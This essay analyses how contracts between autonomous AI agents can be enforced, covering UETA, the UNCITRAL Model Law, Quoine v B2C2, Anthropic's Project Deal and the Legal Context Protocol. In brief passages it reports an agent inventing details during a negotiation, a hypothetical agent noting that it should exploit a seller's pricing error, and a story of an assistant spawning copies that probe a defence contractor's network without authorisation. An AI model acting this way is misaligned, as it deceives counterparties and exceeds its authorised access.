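# Who enforces contracts between autonomous AI agents, and what goes wrong

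## Agreements between AI agents and what it takes to enforce them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering goods or paying for them, without a person approving each one. It runs in a loop, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Companies already use agents to serve customers and process documents, and some of these agents now deal with agents that belong to someone else.

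In its older, legal sense, an "agent" is a person with authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties, such as a sales representative who signs orders for an employer. AI agents do similar work, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the technical definition doesn't require them to be legal persons or to have legal authority for anything they do. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registration system as the remedy. From here on, "agent" means the software.

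A contract is an agreement that each party can hold the other to. Enforcement is whatever makes a party perform the deal or face consequences for not performing. This deliberately broad definition covers a court judgment, a marketplace that closes a seller's account, and a computer program that holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

Suppose a company that trains image-recognition software needs photographs labelled with the names of the objects in them. Its agent agrees to buy 10,000 from a seller's agent for $100, and no human on either side reads the terms. The seller might then deliver only 9,000 images, or 10,000 with careless labels, or nothing. Or the seller might deliver exactly what it promised, and the buyer might not pay.

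### The four jobs of enforcement

Fixing any of this involves four separate jobs. The first is to prove what the two agents agreed, including whether the price was for 10,000 images or for 10,000 correctly labelled ones, and whether Friday was a deadline or an estimate. The second is to find out how many files the seller delivered, when they arrived, and how good the labels are. The third is to decide who, if anyone, is in breach. The fourth is to make the loser pay, since a ruling for $100 is worth nothing without an account to collect it from.

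Courts oversee all four, although they rely on the parties to bring the evidence. But one institution doesn't have to do everything, and some designers of software for agent contracts assume that none will. *PACT* (2026), a draft specification that an individual author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers only the contract layer. Anyone who builds on it needs other sources for proof of the agents' identity, their authority from a principal, a way to pay and a forum for disputes.

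The jobs can also come in a different order. If a third party holds the $100 from the start, collection is already settled when a dispute over the labels begins, and the only difficulty left is judging them.

The jobs are harder than they look, partly because each principal can inspect only its own side of the deal. The buyer can read its own agent's logs but has no right to the seller's. A company that runs every agent in a system can govern all of them, but once agents deal across organisations, as Reid and colleagues point out, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. Cost is also a problem. An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than the whole labelling order, so an enforcer that works well for a million-dollar supply contract may be useless here.

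### What both sides know and what they can prove

Suppose the images arrive on time, and the buyer's agent opens a few dozen and finds vans labeled "car" and cyclists not labeled at all. The seller has the same files and can see the same errors, so both sides know the work is poor, but neither can yet prove it to an outsider. Economists call a fact *observable* if both parties can see it and *verifiable* if they can prove it to an outside enforcer, who can act only on verifiable facts.

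The size of the gap depends on the fact and on the enforcer. Anyone can count files, but checking accuracy takes a standard (is a van a car?) and someone to apply it. At five seconds an image, a reviewer needs almost fourteen hours to check the full batch, which at most wages would cost at least as much as the order itself. Checking a random sample of 400 takes a little over half an hour and gives the error rate to within about five percentage points, nineteen times out of twenty. The two agents could therefore have made quality verifiable by agreeing in advance on a reviewer, a sample of 400, and a rule that more than one error in ten counts as a breach. This also costs something, and it helps only with the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.

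A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. It can check with certainty whether $100 has reached an address on the same blockchain, but it can't determine whether a photograph shows a van unless someone supplies that information.

A buyer can act on what it knows even when nobody can prove it. If it has seen the labels, it can stop ordering from that seller and warn others. But this works only if the seller has a reputation to lose, and an AI agent may not have one.

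### Why the agent itself is a poor target

An AI agent generally cannot be held legally responsible for a bad deal it makes. According to Blycha and colleagues, no AI system yet has legal personhood, so the buyer cannot sue the seller's agent. The closest exception they found is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that runs partly through code. The Marshall Islands and the US state of Wyoming legally recognise some forms of these organisations, but not the software inside them. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, attributes many of the legal problems with AI partly to this lack of personhood. It raises legal personhood for AI as a "potentially radical option" but does not propose it.

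Legal personhood alone would do little for the buyer. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), an AI "person" without assets of its own would be judgment-proof, meaning the buyer could win in court and collect nothing. The paper also raises the problem of deciding which copy is the legal person when a company runs many copies of one model, and whose obligations survive if two systems merge.

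*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) centres on this difficulty. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents to speed up a home network. Three months later, federal investigators arrive to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, but the small agents that probed the equipment no longer exist. The same problem could arise in an ordinary labelling order if the seller starts an agent for that order and deletes it after payment. Nobody would then bear a penalty imposed on the agent.

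There are two broad solutions, which Blycha and colleagues credit to *An Economy of AI Agents*, a paper by the economists Hadfield and Koh. One is to make a human legally responsible for every agent. The other is to give the agent legal personality and assets that can be used to pay a court judgment. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp" that draws on both. It would be a company owned by humans and run by AI systems, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate to have legal effect.

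They argue for going beyond human responsibility because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, so a penalty on the owner will often fail to prevent the harm. They also expect that an AI manager that needs money and computing power to reach its goals would have reason not to lose them in a lawsuit. This is a prediction about how AI systems would behave under a law that nobody has passed. Even under such a law, the buyer of 10,000 images could not collect damages from an A-corp with an empty account, as with any other company that has no money.

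Whichever route the law takes, enforcement has to reach something that outlasts the agent, either money set aside before the deal or the agent's principal. Reaching the principal requires attribution, the legal rule that treats an agent's act as the act of a particular person.

### Project Deal

Little public evidence exists yet on how deals between AI agents turn out. The fullest account is *Project Deal*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes a one-week classified-ads marketplace that the company opened to 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. The answers became the instructions for that employee's agent. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking the employees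 for approval.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel to see whether a stronger model would win better terms. Opus 4.5 was then its frontier model, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest.

| Run | Model behind each agent | Visible to employees | Goods changed hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, with even odds | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, with even odds | No | No |
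| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Employees filled in a survey about all four runs before learning which one was real. In the real run, the agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed runs, employees with Opus, the stronger model, closed about two more deals than employees with Haiku. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller, and the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A poor bargain is not a breach of contract, and contract law mostly holds people to the bargains they made. But most enforcement starts with a complaint, and people can't complain about a loss they haven't noticed.

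Anthropic enforced the deals, and this was easy to do. It promised the volunteers beforehand that they would carry out the exchanges their agents agreed. It gave each of them a $100 budget and paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding what they had earned from sales and subtracting what they had spent, so payment did not depend on buyers keeping their word. The Slack channels held the terms in writing, and people swapped their goods in person. Nobody needed a court, an arbitrator or a smart contract, and Anthropic reports no dispute that required a decision on who was in breach.

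One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A stranger who had spent his own money might well have tried to get out of that deal. In another negotiation, over a free day with a colleague's dog, an agent invented details about having just moved house. This did no harm, but an invented detail about the condition of a bike could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment is decent evidence that agents can reach agreements people are content with, but it is close to the easiest possible test of enforcement because the parties were colleagues and their employer ran the market.

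### The ClawBank and Shodai contract

In the second case, ClawBank and Shodai announced on June 18, 2026 that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and executed a contract with each other. ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and crypto wallets for agents. Shodai makes software that turns an agreement into states and milestones that a program can track. The crypto news outlet Unchained reported the deal in *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract*. A Ricardian contract, which Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, is a single agreement that works both as legal prose for a court and as data or code for a machine.

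According to the companies, the agents agreed on scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked the signed document to a Shodai smart contract. The agreement was for a logo and had one milestone. "This was not a scripted demo," said Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, who said the only goal he set was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

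That wording suggests that both agents were ClawBank's. A promotional article, *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, confirms this and adds that both were incorporated in Ohio. If so, the same company was behind both parties, and neither had much reason to cheat the other or resist paying.

JBizNews reported that in May ClawBank had cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC, a company it said its agent Manfred had formed without direct instruction. The company also obtained a federal tax number. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), the rules for getting such a number, require every applicant other than a government body to name a "responsible party", a natural person who ultimately owns or controls the entity. If the application followed these rules, it named a person whom a counterparty could look for, though owning a company does not by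 itself make a person liable for its debts.

The announcement said the agents had "executed" a contract, but Shodai's developer documentation disclaims both legal finality and "fully autonomous enforcement". Its software moves no value without signed inputs from authorised parties, so payment in the logo deal would depend on someone signing to say that the milestone was met. Whether a logo is good enough is the same kind of question as whether a label is accurate, and if the buyer refuses to sign, the program has nothing to act on.

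The public accounts describe no breach or dispute, and even the promotional article lists open questions about who would be sued, in which forum, and who would judge. If the companies' account is accurate, the deal shows that agents can draft terms, sign them through companies and attach them to code. That partly does the job of proving what was agreed, but the other three jobs never came up.

### The candidates

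Five kinds of enforcer could handle agreements between AI agents. Courts can hold the principal to the deal and order the seizure of property. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, which may or may not be enough for agent commerce. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree on, usually in advance. The arbitrator still needs a trustworthy record of what the agents settled. A smart contract can pay out without anyone's further permission if a program can check the conditions. An escrow holder, which may be a firm or a program, keeps the payment until the seller has performed or someone has decided the dispute. Platform operators, the companies that run the marketplace, payment network or account through which agents deal, can reverse a payment or shut a seller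 out, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

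## Courts that hold the person behind the agent to the deal

The most familiar way to enforce a contract is to sue the other side, and many lawyers think courts can already handle such suits over deals between AI agents without new legislation. They see an agent as a tool, and the person using it as the one who makes the deal. The buyer of 10,000 labelled images could therefore sue the company behind the seller's agent as if a sales representative had signed the order.

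Courts were reasoning this way decades before language models. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the English High Court took a similar view of software that sold insurance. Insurers had set their criteria in advance, the software issued any policy that met them, and the court held each insurer to its policies, even those the insurer didn't yet know about. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both precedents in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) when deciding whether two trading programs had made a contract with each other.

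An old objection to holding people to their agents' deals is that a contract is supposed to express what two people intended, and no person intended the terms the agents agreed on. Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that legal scholarship "recycles" this theory every couple of years. The usual reply is that the people intended to deal through the software and accept the result. The law professor who blogs as profhoffman (2026) thinks this reply works for the easy cases but doubts that it fits every real case. The professor also argues that refusing to enforce such contracts in 2026 amounts to claiming that 49 state legislatures got it wrong.

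### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Those legislatures adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute meant to give American states the same rules for electronic deals. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer.

Section 14 covers contracts made by programs. In the version the Maine Legislature passed, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". This describes the labelling order almost exactly. But section 14 only removes the objection that no person knew of or reviewed the deal. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so a court would have to work out what the agents had agreed about the quality of the labels.

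Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any manner, including by showing how reliable the security procedure was. The seller of the images could point to the account the buyer's agent logged in with, the key it signed with and the card it tried to pay with. If a thief had stolen all of these, the buyer could argue that the order was not its act.

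The statute's drafters assumed that a program can do only what its preset instructions allow. But their official comments mention that artificial intelligence might learn from experience and devise its own instructions, and they leave courts free to read the term "electronic agent" to cover such programs. So courts would have to extend the statute only a little to apply it to today's agents, although it was written for much simpler software.

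Section 10, which covers errors, fits agents less well. Suppose the buyer's agent misreads a price list and agrees to pay $1,000 for the $100 batch. The two companies might have agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a second confirmation of any price above $500. If the buyer followed it and the seller didn't, the buyer could escape the deal, as long as the procedure would have revealed the mistake to the seller. But few agents that meet for the first time will have agreed on such a procedure.

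The section also protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10. The Maine Legislature's text applies when the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must promptly report the mistake. Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110* (2002), also requires the shopper to follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying whatever arrived, and not to have benefited from it. Sellers cannot remove this protection by contract.

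But this protection is worded to cover an error "made by the individual". In a deal between two agents, the software makes the error, and the principal may be a company. The buyer who owes $1,000 must therefore rely on the general law of mistake, which UETA leaves in place but does not explain.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, with AI systems specifically in mind. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but many countries have based their electronic commerce statutes on earlier UNCITRAL texts. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) treats automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

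Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an agent's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the result is surprising. UNCITRAL suggests identifying the user by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. A buyer that rents its agent from a software company is still the user, even though the software company owns the servers and may understand the agent far better. The Model Law does not cover any complaint the buyer has against the software company.

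To settle liability, a court that has decided an order was the buyer's act still has to decide whether the order formed a contract, what the terms were and whether anyone broke them.

Article 8 covers cases where an agent does something unexpected. UNCITRAL made it optional because some delegates thought that existing law was adequate and that a special rule might interfere with it. Under the article, a party can disown what its system did only if that party "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the action was unexpected. The parties can agree to a different rule.

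Suppose the buyer's agent agrees to pay $130 for the images. A buyer who lets an agent haggle can expect it to overpay sometimes, so the first condition fails and the buyer owes $130. If the agent agrees to pay $100,000, both conditions almost certainly hold. Prices around $400 are harder to judge, because the buyer may honestly never have expected to pay that much, while the seller could plausibly have thought the buyer was in a hurry.

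Article 8 is especially useful for deals in which no human took part on either side. Nobody at the seller's company knew about the $100,000 price when the agents agreed to it, so a court could not resolve the case with a test of actual knowledge. The second half of the condition lets the court consider what a reasonable person in the seller's position ought to have known, even if no human knew about the price at the time.

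### Contract terms from the European Law Institute

Companies that don't want to wait for their legislature can write similar rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides clauses for this purpose, drafted in a joint project of the European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL. The text is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, and ELI's governing bodies have not approved it. Two regular trading partners could put the clauses in a framework agreement, or a platform could put them in the terms all its users accept.

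The draft's basic rule is that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. It then gives four alternative ways to handle unexpected outcomes:

| Option | What happens after an unexpected outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A | The outcome does not bind the party whose system produced it. |
| B | That party notifies the other side promptly, and the two may agree to release it. |
| C | That party gives prompt notice that it rejects the outcome, or that it accepts it. |
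| D | That party gives prompt notice that it rejects the outcome, or else it remains bound. |

The parties also choose whether "unexpected" means outside the contract's limits, outside what the parties could reasonably expect, or outside the settings the user gave the system.

None of the four options requires the other side to have known that anything was wrong, which is a big departure from Article 8. A seller could deliver 10,000 good images and then learn that the buyer isn't bound by the price because its agent strayed outside its settings. The draft softens this by requiring each party to match its settings to the limits in the contract, where the seller can read them. But the logs that would prove the agent strayed belong to the buyer. Options C and D also give the buyer a choice that the seller lacks. If the market price moves after the deal, the buyer can keep or reject a surprising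 contract, as long as its notice still counts as prompt.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was by far the largest market-maker there, meaning its own program constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally set its prices from the best twenty orders on the exchange. Boonen had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

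On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program, which lost its outside price data and stopped posting new orders. Over the next six days the old orders ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

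The reversal was a breach because Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was "irreversible". A few weeks earlier, Quoine had posted a risk notice on its website, with a sentence allowing it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that this sentence had never become part of the contract, since Quoine hadn't told users that their terms had changed. The sentence wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, because it concerned prices that the system had garbled, and these prices were what the two programs were designed to produce. Quoine also couldn't rely on an unwritten term allowing reversals, because such a term would contradict the written one. The trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, and the court did not think that Quoine could cancel other people's bargains because it found them unreasonable.

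Quoine's best defence was that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only should have known about the mistake, but took advantage of it unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew, and no human on either side knew about the trades until they were over.

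The four judges in the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so they reasoned that whatever it did followed from choices Boonen had made when he wrote it. They asked whether, when he wrote in the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. They also counted anything that he or anyone else running the program learned between then and the trades, because otherwise a trader could discover a fault in the market, leave the program running and claim ignorance.

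Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that its main purposes were to keep the software running when the exchange had few orders and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because it showed only what he thought after the contracts were made.

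The majority disagreed with the trial judge on two points. The judge had treated the customers' mistake as one about the price, which is a term of the contract. The majority thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a false assumption of that kind does not make a contract void.

The other disagreement, over whether Quoine held the bitcoin in B2C2's account on trust, changed part of the result. The trial judge had found that it did, which would make the bitcoin B2C2's property in Quoine's keeping. The Court of Appeal overturned this finding. Quoine pooled its customers' coins, and the balances in its database did not have to match what was in its wallet, so an account there was more like a bank deposit, a debt that Quoine owed. B2C2 still won on the contract, but a creditor is in a much worse position than an owner if the exchange goes bankrupt. The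 trial judge had also refused to order Quoine to hand over the coins themselves, because bitcoin had risen so much that this would cause Quoine substantial hardship, and had left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let the reversal stand. He thought any reasonable trader who learned what had happened could only have reached the conclusion in Boonen's email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who delegate trading to them do not accept every consequence of an obvious breakdown. He would have made the trades voidable, so that a court could undo them while protecting anyone who had bought the coins from B2C2 in good faith.

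The majority thought that an imaginary trader taking a last look at the deal was "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen a way of trading that allowed no last look. That is a reasonable argument for certainty, but it is less convincing for the two customers, who never chose the price and could hardly have negotiated the exchange's terms. Fu's *Algorithmic Contracts*, a law student's critique of the case, similarly objects that platforms write the standard terms, so users have little chance to bargain for a right to reverse trades.

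### Agents whose output nobody can predict

The majority's method depends on inferring what the programmer had in mind from what the program did. This mostly fails with an agent built on a language model, because the same request can produce different answers and nobody wrote a line of code that set the price. The trial judge in *Quoine* had noticed the problem and expected the law to develop for cases involving a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

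It is also unclear who would count as an AI agent's programmer. One company trains the model, another may build a purchasing product on top of it, and the buyer types in a few sentences about what it wants. Fu points out that the difficulty arises even with ordinary software, which teams write over long periods and often sell off the shelf to strangers. The question was easier in B2C2's case because Boonen happened to have both written the program and helped run the company.

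A court could get around this by focusing on the user, since the majority also took into account what "the person running the algorithm" knew. It would ask what the buyer knew when it wrote the instructions and what it learned before the deal closed. Those instructions always leave things out. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that law and computer science both recognise this problem of under-specification. A buyer that writes "get 10,000 labelled images for about $100" has probably not thought about what its agent should do if a seller mistakenly offers them for ten cents.

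Suppose a seller's agent does exactly that, and the buyer's agent writes in its log that the price looks like an error and that it should accept before the seller notices. Under the majority's rule, the deal might well stand, because no human at the buyer knew about the error or had set out to exploit errors. The rule therefore makes windfalls safer for principals that supervise their agents less. The court did say that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, but a company that leaves an agent unsupervised to save money isn't obviously avoiding knowledge of any particular error.

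A court could close this gap by treating the agent's log as evidence of knowledge. Sartor argued in *Contracts in the Infosphere* (2018) that autonomous agents are the real authors of the contracts they conclude, because people have delegated the thinking to them. On that view, the buyer's agent knew about the error, and a court could treat its knowledge as the buyer's, as it often would with a human employee. Gervais and Nay offer a more cautious version in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think this attribution can achieve the practical results people want from personhood without making the AI a legal person.

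Mance's test is simpler here because the court decides whether a reasonable trader who saw ten cents for 10,000 labelled images would recognise a mistake, regardless of who wrote the software or what was in the log. Article 8 works in much the same way. It might even have changed the result in *Quoine*, since the two customers never contemplated trades at such prices and B2C2 arguably ought to have realised that. B2C2 would have replied that the word "irreversible" in the exchange's terms was an agreement to a different rule, and the outcome would have depended on that argument. For agents whose behaviour nobody can predict, a test based on what the deal looked like seems more workable than one based on what a programmer once thought. But it makes bargains less certain, because a court must decide how good a price can be before the trader who benefits should recognise a mistake.

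*Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compares *Quoine* with a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and denied liability for its answers. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Neither case involved an agent that negotiated its own terms. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity does involve a shopping agent, but it is about whether the agent may use Amazon's site.

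### Zhai, Lee and the companies that shape an agent

Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, concludes that AI agents need no special legal regime because existing contract law is flexible enough to handle their legal status, the validity of the contracts they form and their unexpected outputs. This looks right for status and validity, given the ticket machine, the insurance software and the state statutes. *Quoine* is mixed evidence on unexpected outputs. All five judges believed that courts could adapt existing doctrine to trading programs, but they disagreed about who should keep more than 3,000 bitcoin. Courts can resolve such disputes under existing law, but companies also need to be able to predict the result.

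Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, questions the assumption that an agent works for one person. The companies that design, build and market an agent keep a persistent and largely hidden influence over what it does, even while it appears to act for its user. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals" and argues that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, cannot adequately deal with them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the same phrase a few months earlier for developers, platform providers and advertisers. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the companies that train and host the models to this list, and argues that so many influences break the two-party relationship that agency law assumes.

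In the labelling order, the developer of the buyer's agent might take a commission from certain sellers and train the agent to prefer them. The buyer then pays $100 when it could have paid $80, and never finds out. A human purchasing manager who took secret commissions would breach the duty of loyalty under agency law, and the employer could sue. The software owes no such duty, and the developer may have disclaimed any duty of its own in its terms of use.

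Zhai and Lee mostly answer different questions. Zhai asks whether the seller can hold the buyer to the order, and it can, whatever the developer did. A seller that delivered good images in good faith shouldn't have to investigate who trained the buyer's agent. Lee asks who should bear the loss once the buyer has paid. The Model Law deliberately leaves that question to other law, so a country could adopt every article and still do nothing about shadow principals. Lee proposes adapting the existing tools of agency law rather than abandoning it.

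Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes one possible adaptation, in which a court would treat the company that provides a purchasing agent as the customer's legal agent. The company would then be answerable when its software exceeded the authority the customer gave it. The customer could lose this protection by ratifying the purchase (approving it afterwards). A buyer that discovered the commission and kept using the images might have ratified it.

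The two questions overlap when the same developer supplies both agents. This has already happened in Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude models bargained on both sides of every sale. A human broker who secretly acted for both buyer and seller would be in serious trouble in most legal systems. If a company's training makes its agents settle too quickly, or favour whichever side uses the more expensive model, the terms don't result from either principal's instructions, and the law of mistake offers little help because nobody was mistaken about the terms. Zhai's confidence in existing doctrine seems premature in such cases.

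### Finding the principal, and whether it is worth suing

Even when the law is clear about who is bound by an agent's contract, the other party still has to find that person. Traders on Quoine's exchange were anonymous before a trade, but they could be identified afterwards by their user numbers. A seller who dealt only with an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet may have no comparable way to identify the buyer. The seller can ask a court to make a platform or payment company reveal the customer's name, but that means a separate legal proceeding before suing on the contract. UNCITRAL considered a rule requiring disclosure of information about automated systems, such as the identity of the party deploying them, but decided to leave the matter to other laws. The seller must also prove what the agents agreed, and projects such as the Legal Context Protocol are meant to help with this.

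Contracts are harder to enforce across borders. If the buyer is in Ohio and the seller is in Vietnam, the buyer must find a court with power over the seller, establish which country's contract law applies, and then persuade courts where the seller keeps its money to honour the judgment. No treaty obliges every country to do so. If only one of the two countries has enacted Article 8, whether a surprising order is binding could depend on which country's law applies. Legal scholars have begun to work on these questions, and Private Law Theory, a blog that collects new research, lists an article by Davronbek Abdugaffarov on the liability of companies that deploy contracting agents, the last of three on private international law. If the money is already in a smart contract, a court can order a person to return it but may have no way to make the program do so.

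In *Quoine*, the appeal judgment came 34 months after the April 2017 trades, and the amount of damages was still undecided. That delay was acceptable in a dispute over thousands of bitcoin between two companies that knew where to find each other. The Air Canada case shows that courts can also work cheaply. The passenger recovered about C$800 through an online tribunal for small claims in British Columbia. But the defendant was a large airline with a registered office, and the passenger had kept a screenshot.

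The labelling order is smaller still. A buyer gains from suing only if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of winning and collecting, exceeds the cost of the lawsuit. If the seller delivers 9,000 images instead of 10,000, the buyer loses $10. Even if the buyer were certain to win, it could lose money on the filing fee unless the court ordered the seller to pay the buyer's costs and the seller did so.

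A seller can also work out that leaving 1,000 images out of each of 5,000 orders would gain it $50,000 without giving any single buyer a claim worth more than $10. A company that had placed all 5,000 orders could sue for the full $50,000, so the seller would have good reason to fear it. But if the orders came from 5,000 different buyers, somebody would first have to notice the pattern, find the other buyers and persuade a lawyer to bring a group claim. Agents make the second situation more likely because they make it easy to place small orders with strangers.

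## Arbitration and a provable record of the terms

In April 2026, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, and David Hoffman, who teaches contract law at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. They accept that existing law, including statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, can bind companies to what their agents agree, but they worry about the evidence. People who do business leave emails and drafts, and usually someone remembers the conversation, while two agents may leave only partial logs that contradict each other. Courts will decide the disputes anyway, with doctrines that nobody designed for agents. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the American Arbitration Association's summary of the paper, predicts "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable" outcomes.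 McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build agent commerce to create a reliable record before the lawsuits begin.

McCormack also runs the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which sells dispute resolution. In the AAA podcast transcript *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack argues that a nonprofit with no commercial stake in transaction volume makes a credible neutral organiser. But the AAA does have a stake in how many of those transactions name it to resolve disputes.

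The paper opens with a hypothetical manufacturer whose purchasing agent is badly configured. Over one weekend, the agent closes 12,000 deals containing a clause that makes the manufacturer cover claims against its suppliers, even claims the suppliers caused. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices. McCormack says that by the time anyone notices, the company has ratified most of the deals. The manufacturer would probably contest this, because ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. Either way, even a perfect record wouldn't have saved the manufacturer, because it would help the suppliers prove that its agent accepted the clause. McCormack claims only that a clear record lets the two sides go straight to arguing about authority and ratification instead of spending years establishing what the terms were.

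Agents' records may also be no worse than people's. The agents in Project Deal haggled in writing on Slack, and ClawBank's agents signed a document through an e-signature service. The bigger weakness is that each company controls its own logs and could alter them.

### The Legal Context Protocol

On June 24, 2026, the AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, released the Legal Context Protocol, a free, open standard for locating the terms of a deal and proving later what they were. The press release, reproduced in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026), lists 17 other founding contributors, including Google, IBM and the payments company Circle.

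Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only that a seller put a small file with the download location of its terms at a fixed address on its website. An agent then always knows where to look, but the file alone does not stop the seller from changing the terms later.

A seller that wants to offer proof adds a hash. This is a fingerprint that software computes from a file, here a string of 64 characters. Anyone who computes it from the same file gets the same string, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, sets out how an agent would use the hash before paying. The Legal Context Protocol also allows for terms written for a single deal, which is what the labelling order needs:

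1. The seller's agent writes down the agreed terms: 10,000 images for $100 by Friday, with a breach if more than one label in ten is wrong in a random sample of 400. It computes the hash of this file.
2. It sends the buyer's agent an offer that contains the hash and a temporary link to the file.
3. The buyer's agent downloads the file, computes the hash for itself and compares the two. If they differ, it stops.
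4. If they match, the agent checks the terms against its instructions, saves a copy of the file and pays. The seller's system records the hash with the payment.
5. The seller sends a receipt with the same hash and keeps its own copy of the file.
6. If the seller later insists that the deal was for 9,000 images, the buyer computes the hash of its saved file again. It matches the hash recorded with the payment, and a file with "9,000" in it would not.

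The order of these steps protects the buyer from a seller that changes the terms between the agent's first visit and the payment.

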